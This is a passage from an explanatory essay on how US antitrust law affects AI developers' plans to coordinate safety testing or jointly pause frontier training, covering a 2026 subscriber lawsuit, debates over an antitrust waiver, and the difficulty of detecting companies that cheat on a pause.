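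Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk in each.

| Version | What commits the developers | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, and possibly automatic illegality |
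| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Separate contracts with an auditor do not remove the antitrust problem, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. With an independent auditor and objective tests, the developers could at least argue for case-by-case review.

The more firmly developers commit to a private agreement to pause, the greater the legal risk. A pause is more likely to hold if developers must notify each other, submit to checks and face consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

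OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could count as an agreement to restrict output.

### Three examples

If two developers tested each other's models for hacking ability and exchanged the results, a court would probably judge the exchange case by case. Customers gain from safer models, but the exchange would become legally riskier if the companies also shared their prices or planned release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust worries may be discouraging companies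 from testing unreleased models together. Testing unreleased models would be more useful because it could find dangers before release, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell. The wish to protect trade secrets could therefore explain just as well why the companies tested only public models.

Several developers might agree, through a standards organisation, that a model should pass a certain hacking test before release. Federal law already gives such organisations case-by-case review. A developer that passes quickly can release quickly, so the standard does not necessarily reduce competition. But large companies could choose a test that is too expensive for a small rival. They could also agree that nobody may release a model until everyone has passed, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary restriction of output.

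A joint halt to training is the riskiest of the three. If three developers agree to stop for three months, they are also agreeing to delay products they would have sold, and a court might condemn the halt without considering their reasons. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Suppose a developer sells $17 billion of services in a quarter, about as much as Anthropic does, and a court finds that the halt made those services worth 5% less to customers. The customers' loss is $850 million, so the developer owes three times that, or $2.55 billion. That is more than the $2 billion the hypothetical developer saves when its rivals wait too.

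### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies agreed to slow down, which would make a subscription less valuable.

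According to the complaint, the companies coordinated largely in public. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs trace the plan to the July statement by AI companies' employees. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

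The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and leaders can publicly endorse the same idea without promising each other anything. Three days before the suit, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. His statement helps show that the companies were in contact, though they may have discussed tests and security without agreeing on a pace of development. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

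### Whether to grant a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the problem in the same September essay, writing that the government need not take part in companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

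The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different activities. Companies can probably share safety methods under existing law, as Altman implies. A promise to train more slowly carries much more legal risk. An informal assurance from officials would not remove that risk, because even if the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue unless Congress changed the law.

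The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would change antitrust law only for sharing information about risks from frontier models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It probably would not protect a joint halt. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before 2027, according to Claims Journal in September.

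Broader requests have met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration complained that the companies want protection from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

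In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that cared nothing for safety could also profit from waiting together. The extra profit might come partly from fewer accidents and partly from charging the same price for an older model. Once companies could lawfully discuss how fast to train, they could also use the talks to agree on release dates and prices, and an outsider would have trouble telling which delays were needed for safety.

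Hanley and Rao want a structure for safety talks, rather than an exemption, that can serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The law already offers some structures. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan.

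For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. At least one was open to an exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. These are the opinions of a few specialists, but they agree more than the public debate would suggest.

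Guidance is scarce at the moment. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to write new ones. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responds to that inquiry.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

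Even a lawful agreement would fail if companies could cheat on it. Suppose two developers agree to a year-long halt, with the same payoffs each quarter as in the two-developer game. A company that secretly continues earns $8 billion a quarter instead of $7 billion. When its rival finds out, both race and earn $5 billion. If the rival finds out after one quarter, the cheating company gains $1 billion and then loses $6 billion over the rest of the year, but if it takes three quarters, the company gains $3 billion and loses only $2 billion.

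Quick detection would not prevent cheating in the last quarter of an agreement, when a company has no future cooperation to lose. A contract could penalize cheating, but American courts generally refuse to enforce promises that violate antitrust law. So a developer that kept an illegal agreement could be sued by its customers and still have no remedy against a rival that broke it.

An inspector can count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell which they were doing, the inspector would also need records of the chips' activity, and perhaps people inside the company. Competitors should not see each other's records, which would reveal their plans. An auditor could keep the records confidential and report only whether each company had complied, so the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme has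 a practical advantage as well as a legal one.

The companies would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes. Anthropic wants a pause to cover well-resourced developers in several countries, but an American auditor has no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

### Constraint or excuse

Antitrust law seems to prevent some cooperation. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they do not collaborate more. This evidence is second-hand, and companies that never wanted to cooperate could use legal advice as an excuse. But Anthropic was asking regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024, well before it sold shares to the public or proposed a common slowdown. The speed of the September lawsuit also makes the lawyers' caution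 look sensible.

Antitrust law is a much weaker explanation for the absence of a long joint halt. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No developer paused, though each could lawfully have done so alone. Felstead argues that none did because none could be confident the others would follow.

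An exemption also cannot make unwilling companies join. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of a cartel of AI developers. In the hypothetical case, a delay costs $3 billion if the developer acts alone, including $2 billion of business that goes to rivals, and competition allows it to sacrifice $2 billion. If the rivals that join an agreement would have taken a fraction *x* of that business, the delay becomes affordable when

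3 − 2*x* ≤ 2,

so *x* must be at least one half. In practice it might have to be higher, because some customers of the companies that paused would move to Meta or another developer that had not.

Antitrust law is most likely to be the deciding obstacle when companies already want to cooperate in modest ways, such as by testing each other's unreleased models. Even if Congress removed the legal risk of a joint halt, developers would still need more of their rivals to take part and a way to detect cheating. Antitrust law also allows a company that wants a halt to ask Congress to impose one on every developer.
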